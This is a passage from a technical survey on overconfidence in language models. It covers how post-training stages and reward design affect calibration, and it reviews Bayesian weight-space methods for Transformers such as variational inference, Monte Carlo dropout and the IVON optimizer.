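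When Ren and colleagues switched off only the heads that support confident errors, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell to 20%, which is worse than guessing among four options, and its ECE rose to 0.47. Those heads evidently contribute to right answers as well as wrong ones, so the results don't show that they specifically produce overconfidence. Switching off a random set of heads was about as harmful. But Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and removing eight at random would not normally reduce accuracy to 21%, so the random set was probably much larger than the one CoCHI removes. If so, the comparison doesn't show that CoCHI's choice of heads is better than choosing eight at random.

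Switching off a head is also an imperfect way to measure what it does, because other heads can compensate. In GPT-2 Small, removing head L10H7 often causes another head, L11H10, to suppress copying more strongly. McDougall and colleagues estimate that in one narrow task these two heads account for 39% of the compensation for removing other important heads.

The confidence a language model states in words may have a separate source. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence to circuits, which are small sets of connected components inside the model. Intervening on these circuits changed the stated confidence, and largely the same circuits appeared across datasets. Such circuits could make a model sound certain even when its token probabilities are well calibrated.

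## Finding the cause in language models: instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then usually with methods that reward some answers over others. Base models are often well calibrated on factual questions, and much of the overconfidence in chat assistants appears during post-training, though studies disagree about how much each stage adds.

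### Why pretraining favors calibration

Pretraining minimizes log loss, which is the NLL of each next token. If token $k$ follows a passage with true frequency $p_k$ and the model gives it probability $q_k$, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_k p_k\log q_k = \mathbb{H}(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $\mathbb{H}(p)$ does not depend on the model, so the loss is lowest at the true probabilities, where the divergence is zero.

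Image classifiers trained on small datasets minimize the same loss and still become overconfident, because they can fit every training example. A language model has less opportunity to do this during pretraining, because most passages appear only once or a few times. Its loss on the training text therefore stays close to its loss on new text. The small Vision Transformer that trained on new images throughout stayed well calibrated for the same reason.

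*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds an argument from optimization. If a model gives too much probability to the texts it considers likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment therefore can't have the error at a minimum of the loss. The argument covers only one probability threshold, so it does not guarantee a low ECE.

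In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to the meaning of whole answers. If a model chooses between two answers with 70% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, its expected loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They assume, but do not prove, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. An adjustment should be easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

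To test this, they measured a model's confidence by how many of its 50 responses to a question agreed in meaning. Across more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models that answered immediately were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the responses.

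A calibrated model still makes errors. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When a calibrated model produces a wrong date, it gives that date a low probability.

### Confident errors before and after post-training

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It measures confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and counts wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The last column is calculated from those counts.

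| Model | ECE, base → post-trained | Confident errors, base → post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

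The number of confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold, partly because post-trained models gave many more confident answers, both right and wrong. The last column removes that effect. A calibrated model should be wrong on no more than 5% of the answers it gives with confidence of at least 0.95. All five base models met that standard, and none of the post-trained models did.

The exact sizes are less certain because the paper's results conflict. In these results, post-training lowers Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 55% to 46%, but the separate results for each dataset show its accuracy rising on both. Calibration worsens in both sets of results. Annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 98.6% were real factual mistakes, so faulty scoring can't explain the increase.

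Part of the increase in confident errors comes from the chat template, the markers and role labels that software puts around each message. Huang and colleagues tested three post-trained models with and without the template. Llama-3-8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 637 after post-training with the template and 108 without it, so the changed parameters alone account for only 90 of the 619 extra errors. They account for about half in Mistral-7B and about a third in Qwen3-8B. Huang and colleagues concluded that parameter changes explain most of the increase, but their counts don't support this.

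The template mattered much less on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of models on MMLU. The average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models without the template and 0.220 with it. The template may matter less here because it can change how a model phrases a free-form answer, while a multiple-choice answer is always a single letter.

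### What each stage adds

The developers of Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, released a copy of the model after every stage. Huang and colleagues ran their questions on each copy:

| Stage completed | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% |
| Direct preference optimization | 621 | 12% |
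| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 852 | 13% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest proportional increase, even though it minimizes the same log loss as pretraining. Log loss favors calibration only on data like the training data. The example answers used in fine-tuning usually give one reply without expressing doubt, even when the base model never learned the fact, so they may teach the model to answer confidently when it doesn't know. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also cause ordinary overfitting.

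Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one of which a person or another model preferred. Let $\Delta$ be the increase in the preferred answer's log probability since DPO began, minus the increase in the rejected answer's. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. This is the two-class cross-entropy loss with $\beta\Delta$ as the margin, so training continues to widen the gap even after the model clearly favors the preferred answer.

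Huang and colleagues changed the loss function so that widening the gap beyond a limit no longer lowers the loss. The limit is lower when the original model was less certain. After eight passes over the preference data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the limit and 2,409 without it. After one pass, the counts were 1,591 and 1,630, so the limit mainly prevents damage from prolonged training.

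### Rewarding only correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses software to check each answer, usually giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

To see why this favors certainty, suppose a model can't tell a set of questions apart. Answer A is right for 60% of them, B for 30% and C for 10%. If the model gives the answers with probabilities $q_A$, $q_B$ and $q_C$, its average reward is

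$$0.6\,q_A+0.3\,q_B+0.1\,q_C.$$

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Average reward | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.59 | 1.85 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | Infinite |

The reward is highest when the model always answers A, which gives it a confidence of 1 but an accuracy of 60%. Log loss is lowest at the calibrated probabilities in the first row.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a proof that RLVR leads to overconfidence, but the proof shows only that putting all the probability on a single correct solution gives the highest reward. The paper's appendix shows that any way of spreading the probability over correct solutions gives the same reward, so the proof does not establish that training must end in certainty. The example above does not have this problem because only one answer has the highest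 chance of being right.

They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, the model's average confidence rose from 0.88 to 0.98. Across five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.796 to 0.749, so the model's confidence became less useful for choosing which answers to trust.

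Ma and colleagues base their claim of growing overconfidence on another measure, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the paper's formula, this measure is part of the ECE and can't exceed it, yet 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248. They probably averaged over only the overconfident predictions. If so, the remaining overconfidence grew more severe while the total calibration error shrank.

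Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared three training methods on the same model and data. Each version started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and was trained for 1,600 steps. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the probabilities of the allowed labels add to 1. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes", rescaled in the same way over "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over seven tasks.

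| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper's abstract states that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but both slightly reduced the ECE, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. Only DPO lowered the AUROC. Reinforcement learning had already shaped the starting model, so the experiment is better evidence of how to correct such a model's confidence than of how it became unreliable.

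The success of supervised fine-tuning also supports a narrower conclusion than the paper suggests. The training data covered the same seven tasks and included examples of judging answers as right or wrong, so the model directly practiced the skill that was tested. Tülu 3 did not get this direct practice from its general instruction tuning.

The repair did make confidence thresholds more useful. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer is below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the system looked up from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. With the fine-tuned model, the share rose from 2% to 84%.

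A separate reward for confidence can also improve calibration. Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after each answer, and rewarded it when that confidence was close to a target. The target depended on whether the answer was right and how often the group of answers sampled for the same question were right. This reward affected only the tokens that stated the confidence. The ECE of the stated confidence was 0.128, compared with 0.372 after ordinary GRPO, with no loss of accuracy.

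### Confident wording, guessing and a model's own answers

Developers often train a reward model on human judgments and then use its scores in reinforcement learning. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), annotators often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and reward models inherit that preference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and others, who found that reward models were biased toward confident responses, whether or not the responses were correct. A language model trained on such scores can score higher by sounding certain without becoming more accurate.

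Benchmarks create a similar incentive. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. If an answer is right with probability $p$, its expected score is

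$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p>t$. With a target of 0.75, an error costs 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2), so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.6.

This argument explains why developers who aim for high benchmark scores might produce models that guess. It does not by itself explain why a model would assign a high token probability to a guess. Kalai and colleagues also did not test whether changing the scoring would improve calibration. Right-or-wrong grading affects the model more directly in RLVR, where it is the training signal.

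Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They placed each of the four options of an MMLU question in either the model's previous reply or the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the option was in the model's reply, depending on how they asked. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

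The confidences in the four options should add up to 100%, since only one is right. They totaled 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and 135% to 243% when they came from the user. Moving an answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining, but does not remove it. The role label may not explain the whole difference, because the prompts also differed slightly in wording: one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

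### Disagreements about mathematics and confidence

Ma and colleagues report that all the base models they tested were overconfident on competition mathematics, with an ECE above 0.3. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately and underconfident when they reasoned first. Much of this conflict arises because the two papers use "base" differently. The models Ma and colleagues label "Base" in their results include Qwen3-8B in its ordinary chat mode and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both of which had already been post-trained. Their results therefore do not show that pretraining alone makes a model overconfident on mathematics.

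The studies also measure confidence differently. Suppose an answer is a four-token name whose first token has a probability of 0.82 and whose other tokens have probabilities close to 1. The probability of the whole name is about 0.82, but Huang and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is about 0.95 and high enough to count as confident.

Longer replies can lower a model's measured confidence. One Mistral-7B model's confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning because it had started to answer in full sentences. The ordinary words in those sentences were less probable, which reduced the mean token probability, although the model's probability distribution for the first token had become more concentrated.

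Agreement between samples, which worked well for base models, can also fail after post-training. When Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, 68% of the errors recurred consistently. A score based on disagreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51, barely better than chance, for post-trained ones.

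### Confidence in recent frontier models

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) compared the stated confidence of several leading models in July 2026 with their accuracy. The models had to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Random guessing would be 33% accurate.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
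| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The models ranged from strongly underconfident to strongly overconfident. The test used only three texts, chosen because their style did not fit the writers' ages, so it can't show how well calibrated these models are in general. It does show that high average confidence doesn't always come with high accuracy, even among models released at about the same time.

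### What the cause implies for a Bayesian correction

A posterior over the weights represents uncertainty due to limited data. Using one is reasonable when a developer fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples and many settings of the weights fit them about equally well. But it does not correct overconfidence caused by a reward that favors certainty. In the example with answers A, B and C, every setting that gets the highest reward gives A a probability of 1, so averaging over those settings also gives 1.

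Suppose the calibrated margin is 2.2, which gives a confidence of 0.90, but post-training raises the margin to 8, which gives 0.9997. Under the two-class approximation, a Bayesian average would restore a confidence of 0.90 only if the margin had a standard deviation of about 5.6. Bayes' rule does not ensure that the posterior is that wide, and more data would normally narrow it.

If post-training has inflated every margin by the same factor, a temperature of about 3.6 corrects them all. Temperature scaling is not enough if post-training has also made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In that case, changing the training objective addresses the cause more directly.

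## Putting a distribution over all the weights

The most literal way to apply Bayes' rule to a Transformer is to give every trained weight its own probability distribution. Early attempts often produced worse models than ordinary training, and some learned almost nothing. In 2024 an optimizer called IVON trained language models with up to 773 million parameters this way, taking about a fifth longer than ordinary training. It also improved calibration on images, mostly by averaging the predictions from 64 passes through the network.

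### Bayes by Backprop

Blundell and colleagues named their version of variational inference Bayes by Backprop. In a Transformer it can cover the matrices that make the queries, keys and values, the output matrix $W^O$, the feed-forward layers and the token embeddings. Each training step runs the network with one draw of every weight, $w=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$ (its mean plus its standard deviation times random noise), and backpropagation gives the gradient $g$ of the total training loss with respect to each $w$. If the prior on $w$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the gradients of the negative ELBO are

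$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\mu}: \; g+\frac{\mu-\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2}, \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\sigma}: \; g\,\epsilon+\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

The same $g$ serves both, so the method needs no second backward pass. The term $g\epsilon$ is positive on average when random changes to the weight raise the loss, and it then reduces $\sigma$. The term $-1/\sigma$ widens the distribution. If the loss has curvature $h$ (its second derivative) in the direction of $w$, the two sides balance at

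$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{h+1/\sigma_0^2}.$$

With a prior standard deviation of 1, a weight with a curvature of 99 ends up with a standard deviation of 0.1. A weight that has no effect on the loss keeps its standard deviation of 1.

Training on minibatches requires dividing the KL term among them. It can be split equally, but Blundell and colleagues got good results by giving about half of it to the first minibatch of each pass through the data, a quarter to the second, and so on, so that the influence of the prior dominates early in the pass and gives way to that of the data.

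### The first Bayesian Transformers

*Bayesian Layers* (Tran, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2018) applied this to a translation model with 2.8 billion parameters, putting distributions over the attention matrices and the feed-forward layers. This raised the number of trained quantities to over 5 billion, so the distributions covered most of the network, although later work describes them as covering a subset of the layers. Training used up to 512 of Google's TPU processor cores. The paper reports that the model matched the best perplexities of the time and that its predictions varied more between draws. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average NLL per token, so a perplexity of 40 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely words. The paper gives no calibration figures, and greater variation alone does not make a model calibrated.

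Xue, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Transformer Language Models for Speech Recognition*, varied how much of a six-block Transformer was Bayesian. The model scored candidate transcripts of telephone conversations. The table gives its test perplexity when its predictions are mixed with those of a simple model of four-word sequences.

| Feed-forward layers with a distribution | Perplexity |
|---|---|
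| None | 41.50 |
| Block 1 | 40.65 |
| Blocks 1–2 | 41.11 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 42.45 |
| Blocks 1–4 | 47.54 |
| Blocks 1–5 | 54.19 |
| All six | 74.50 |

Making one layer Bayesian helped slightly, but making six layers Bayesian nearly doubled the perplexity. Xue and colleagues suggest that most of the variability in the data belongs in the lowest block and that the parameters above it should be close to fixed. But the results would look the same if noise from several random layers accumulated and made training harder.

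This experiment is weak evidence about Bayesian averaging. Xue and colleagues used only the mean weights at test time to save computation, so the small gain came from the change in training. They also centered the prior on the weights of an already trained Transformer. Cinquin and colleagues object that this is not strictly Bayesian, because a prior should not depend on the data it will be combined with.

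### Where the dropout masks belong

Monte Carlo dropout avoids doubling the parameters by treating each random mask as a draw of the weights. *BayesFormer* (Sankararaman, Wang and Fang, 2022) works out where the masks must go in a Transformer for that interpretation to hold. It assumes that each row of each weight matrix is near zero with probability $p$ and near its trained values otherwise. Dropout zeroes a row by zeroing the input entry that multiplies it, so every weight matrix needs a mask on its own input.

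BayesFormer applies dropout differently from standard practice. It draws separate masks for the query, key and value matrices because they are separate matrices, even though all three receive the same token vectors. It also draws new masks for each head and layer. It drops the usual dropout mask on the attention weights, and it masks the input before the embedding step instead of after it, so a mask can remove a whole word.

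The benefits were small on most tasks. The average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 84.6 to 85.0, and a translation score rose from 34.5 to 34.8. Gains were larger after pretraining on less text, which fits the aim of reducing overfitting. Only one test used the uncertainty itself, to choose which sentences people should label for further training. With few labels, BayesFormer's choices led to a score more than 4 points higher than those of a model with ordinary dropout. Sankararaman and colleagues measured accuracy and overfitting, not calibration error.

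*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) raises a deeper objection that applies even when dropout is placed correctly. It argues that dropout is better described as a model with a prior over masks, in which training finds one best value for each weight but never updates the distribution over masks, so the masks used at test time still come from the prior. In BayesFormer, too, the researchers chose the dropout rate from 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and training does not adjust it.

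### A Transformer that learned nothing

Cinquin and colleagues ran the most direct test of weight-space inference in Transformers. They classified MNIST's handwritten digits with a two-block Vision Transformer and labeled parts of speech in English sentences with a one-block Transformer. Both networks had one attention head and vectors of length 32. The Laplace approximation in the table fits a Gaussian around the weights after ordinary training.

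| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST NLL | MNIST ECE | Tagging accuracy | Tagging ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.979 | 0.074 | 0.022 | 0.971 | 0.030 |
| Ensemble of 30 | 0.983 | 0.113 | 0.033 | 0.971 | 0.026 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.981 | 0.064 | 0.020 | 0.964 | 0.031 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.972 | 0.088 | 0.035 | 0.959 | 0.048 |
| Gaussian VI, first attention layer | 0.959 | 0.135 | 0.041 | 0.959 | 0.034 |
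| Gaussian VI, all weights | 0.101 | 3.18 | 0.097 | 0.871 | 0.052 |

With a distribution over all its weights, the digit classifier was right 10% of the time, no better than chance. Its NLL was worse than the 2.30 it would have scored by giving each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. Changing the Gaussian to a Laplace, logistic, Cauchy or Student distribution left the accuracy at about 10%. On two synthetic time series, VI over all the weights also did worse than ordinary training.

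The researchers suspected the prior, so they drew weights from the usual Gaussian prior, ran MNIST images through the untrained network, and measured the entropy of its predictions. The entropy ranged from about 1 to 2.3, the highest possible value for ten classes. (The paper gives the unit as bits, but 2.3 is the maximum in natural logarithms.) An entropy of 1 is equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over about three digits, so some draws gave fairly confident predictions before any training.

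A prior that looks modest for each weight can have this effect because each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its weights. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a plain network with four hidden layers of 50 units. If every weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, the output has a standard deviation of about 1,000. Logits on that scale would produce probabilities of almost exactly 0 or 1.

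To find better priors, Cinquin and colleagues trained 900 Transformers in the ordinary way and examined their weights. The weights looked Gaussian in models trained on digits and tagging but had heavier tails in those trained on time series. Priors based on these findings raised the entropy of the untrained network close to its maximum. They improved the likelihood on MNIST by 6% to 33%, depending on the family of distributions, and changed it by −0.3% to 2.2% on tagging.

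On MNIST, the better prior improved the Gaussian family's NLL by 27%, which would bring it from 3.18 down to 2.32, almost exactly the score for uniform guessing. The prior probably made the network less confident but no better at recognizing digits.

These networks and datasets were very small, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would behave in a large pretrained model. In a later comparison, the older training method, Bayes by Backprop, trained a convolutional network to 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a harder task than MNIST. The collapse on MNIST therefore probably reflects the MNIST network's prior and training as well as the approximation.

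### What theory proves about independent weights

Mean-field VI treats the weights as independent, and this assumption alone can cause overconfidence. Foong and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Take two inputs $p$ and $q$ on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and a third input $r$ between them that is closer to the origin than either. Under any mean-field Gaussian, the variance of the output satisfies

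$$\mathbb{V}[f(r)]\le \mathbb{V}[f(p)]+\mathbb{V}[f(q)].$$

Suppose the training data form two clusters, at $p$ and $q$, and the output has a standard deviation of 0.1 at each. Its standard deviation at $r$ then can't exceed 0.14, however far apart the clusters are. For Monte Carlo dropout, the limit is 0.1 if the inputs aren't masked. Near-exact methods gave much higher uncertainty in the gap, so the approximation is at fault, and no choice of prior or optimizer can fix it.

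The proof relies on the fact that when the output weights are independent, the variances contributed by the hidden units add and cannot cancel. Each unit's contribution grows with the square of its activation. A mean-field distribution excludes correlations between weights, which could otherwise make the contributions cancel near the data but not in the gap.

The limit disappears with a second hidden layer. Foong and colleagues prove that such a network, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions as closely as desired on a bounded region. This proves only that a good mean-field distribution exists, but in their experiments, maximizing the ELBO in deeper networks could still produce too little uncertainty between clusters.

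*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves that the best mean-field fit can also fail in the opposite way, by learning nothing. The main theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth with Gaussian noise on the labels, a standard Gaussian prior, and an odd activation function such as tanh, where changing the input's sign changes the output's sign. As the layers get wider, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior approach those of the prior, while the exact posterior of the same network continues to fit the data.

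For one hidden layer of width $M$ and inputs $x$ with $D$ entries, the difference between the average prediction under the fitted distribution $q$ and under the prior $p$ is at most

$$\frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{1+\|x\|^2/D}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The divergence has an upper bound that does not depend on the width. The KL term is zero when $q$ equals the prior, so the optimal $q$ can't have a divergence larger than its improvement in fit over the prior, and a fixed dataset limits that improvement. In a wider network, the same limited divergence is shared among more weights. If the divergence is 10 and $\|x\|^2=D$, the average prediction can differ from the prior's by at most 0.94 at a width of 100 and 0.094 at a width of 10,000.

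Coker and colleagues point out that their bounds are too loose to apply to networks of ordinary width, and they give a counterexample for ReLU, which is not an odd function. Transformers usually use GELU, which is not odd either, and they contain attention and layer normalization. The theorem is therefore a plausible explanation for underfitting in Bayesian Transformers, but it does not prove that they must underfit.

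A network that has learned nothing can appear well calibrated. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 by VI from 12 starting widths for the weight distributions. The widest start gave an accuracy of 9.9%, an NLL of 2.303 and an ECE of 0.003, because the network gave each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1 and was right about a tenth of the time. The best start gave an accuracy of 92.7% and an ECE of 0.007, so anyone choosing by ECE alone would have picked the useless network. Partial underfitting was easier to spot, since a run with 83% accuracy had an ECE of 0.110.

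### Cold posteriors

One way to reduce underfitting is to give the data more influence than Bayes' rule allows. With $N$ training examples and average loss $\bar\ell$, VI minimizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\bar\ell(\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

Setting $\lambda=N$ gives the ordinary ELBO with its sign reversed. Setting $\lambda=10N$ counts every example ten times and gives what researchers call a cold posterior, with a temperature of $N/\lambda$, here 0.1. Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that cold posteriors often predict better than the posterior at temperature 1. This is awkward for Bayesian methods, because if the model and prior were right, no temperature should do better on average than 1.

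Coker and colleagues suggest that cooling may compensate for a KL term that is too strong in wide mean-field networks. That can't fully explain the effect, since Wenzel and colleagues found it with sampling methods that do not assume independent weights. A poor prior is another possible cause, because cooling reduces the prior's influence, and the MNIST experiments show how poor a standard prior can be. Others attribute the effect to the data. Benchmark creators often discarded ambiguous examples, which left labels cleaner than the likelihood assumes, so each label deserves more weight. Cropping and flipping images also gives the network more distinct examples than the $N$ in the formula. Several of these causes could operate together.

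Cooling worsens calibration. It narrows the posterior, so the draws agree more and averaging them lowers the confidence less. At a temperature near zero, the method becomes ordinary training.

### IVON: changing the optimizer

Shen and colleagues kept the mean-field Gaussian and changed how training finds it. Most Transformers learn with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, or with AdamW, a variant that handles weight decay separately. Their method, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), has nearly the same form. Let $\bar g$ be a running average of the gradients, $s$ a running average of their squares, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\delta$ the weight decay. Leaving out minor corrections, the updates are

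$$\text{Adam:}\quad \mu\leftarrow\mu-\alpha\,\frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{s}}, \qquad\qquad \text{IVON:}\quad \mu\leftarrow\mu-\alpha\,\frac{\bar g+\delta\mu}{h+\delta}, \quad \sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}}.$$

Adam computes its gradient at the current weights. IVON computes it at weights $\theta$ drawn from the current distribution, and $h$ is a running estimate of the curvature of the average loss. Each step supplies a new estimate from the gradient $\hat g$ at the drawn weights:

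$$\hat h=\hat g\,\frac{\theta-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

This works because, near $\mu$, the gradient changes by about the curvature times $\theta-\mu$, and $(\theta-\mu)^2$ averages $\sigma^2$. A single estimate is noisy and can be negative, which could make $\sigma$ undefined. IVON therefore updates $h$ by

$$h\leftarrow h+r(\hat h-h)+\frac{r^2(\hat h-h)^2}{2(h+\delta)},$$

where $r$ is a small constant, typically 0.00001. With the last term, $h+\delta$ can never fall by more than half in one step, so it stays positive.

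When $\lambda=N$, the formula for $\sigma$ gives the same balance between curvature and prior that Bayes by Backprop is trained to reach. IVON computes $\sigma$ directly from the curvature, while Bayes by Backprop learns it by following a noisy gradient. The running average $h$ replaces Adam's $s$, so IVON stores no more numbers per weight than Adam does.

Shen and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2 from scratch on 49 billion tokens. Using IVON instead of AdamW lowered perplexity from 18.1 to 17.9 for the model with 125 million parameters, from 14.5 to 14.1 for 355 million, and from 13.0 to 12.6 for 773 million. Averaging more than eight draws lowered perplexity further. They describe IVON as needing nearly the same compute as AdamW, but their timings show that it took 23% longer for the smallest model and 19% longer for the middle one.

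Perplexity does not measure calibration alone, and the clearest calibration results come from convolutional image classifiers. In the table, SGD means stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which updates the weights using a running average of the gradients.

| Training and prediction | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 0.066 | 64.1% | 0.278 |
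| SGD | 76.6% | 0.038 | 74.5% | 0.113 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.035 | 74.5% | 0.152 |
| IVON, 64 draws | 77.5% | 0.022 | 75.1% | 0.021 |

On CIFAR-100, IVON's mean weights were worse calibrated than SGD's weights. Averaging the predictions from 64 sets of weights drawn from IVON's distribution removed most of the calibration error, but required 64 forward passes per image.

On CIFAR-10, IVON was more accurate than Bayes by Backprop and had a lower ECE, 0.008 against 0.053. Monte Carlo dropout matched IVON's ECE but had a slightly worse NLL. An ensemble of five ordinary networks had a better NLL than IVON, 0.198 against 0.219. The comparison leaves out temperature scaling, which could have removed much of the ordinary networks' calibration error.

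There is separate evidence that the fitted distribution resembles the real posterior. An earlier version of IVON won both tracks of a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior computed on hundreds of TPUs. The winning entry combined several separately trained IVON models, so it was more flexible than a single mean-field Gaussian.

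### Declining to answer questions about pictures

Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, tested IVON on Transformers that must decide when to refuse to answer. They fine-tuned three models that choose among 3,129 possible answers to a question about a picture. The table gives results for the largest model, BEiT-3 large, on the VQAv2 benchmark. Coverage is the largest share of questions the model could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 1%.

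| Training and prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Coverage at 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 78.6% | 0.039 | 32.2% |
| AdamW, ensemble of three | 79.5% | 0.020 | 37.0% |
| AdamW with Monte Carlo dropout, 64 passes | 78.4% | 0.018 | 34.5% |
| IVON, mean weights only | 79.0% | 0.035 | 35.4% |
| IVON, 64 draws | 78.9% | 0.018 | 37.1% |

IVON answered more questions than dropout at the same calibration error. Even its mean weights, which need only one pass, did slightly better than 64 passes with dropout. The 64-draw result comes partly from a new rule that ranks answers by the average probability of the top answer minus its standard deviation across draws. An answer with an average of 0.95 scores 0.93 if the standard deviation is 0.02, but only 0.80 if it is 0.15. Ranking by the average alone gave 36.0% coverage.

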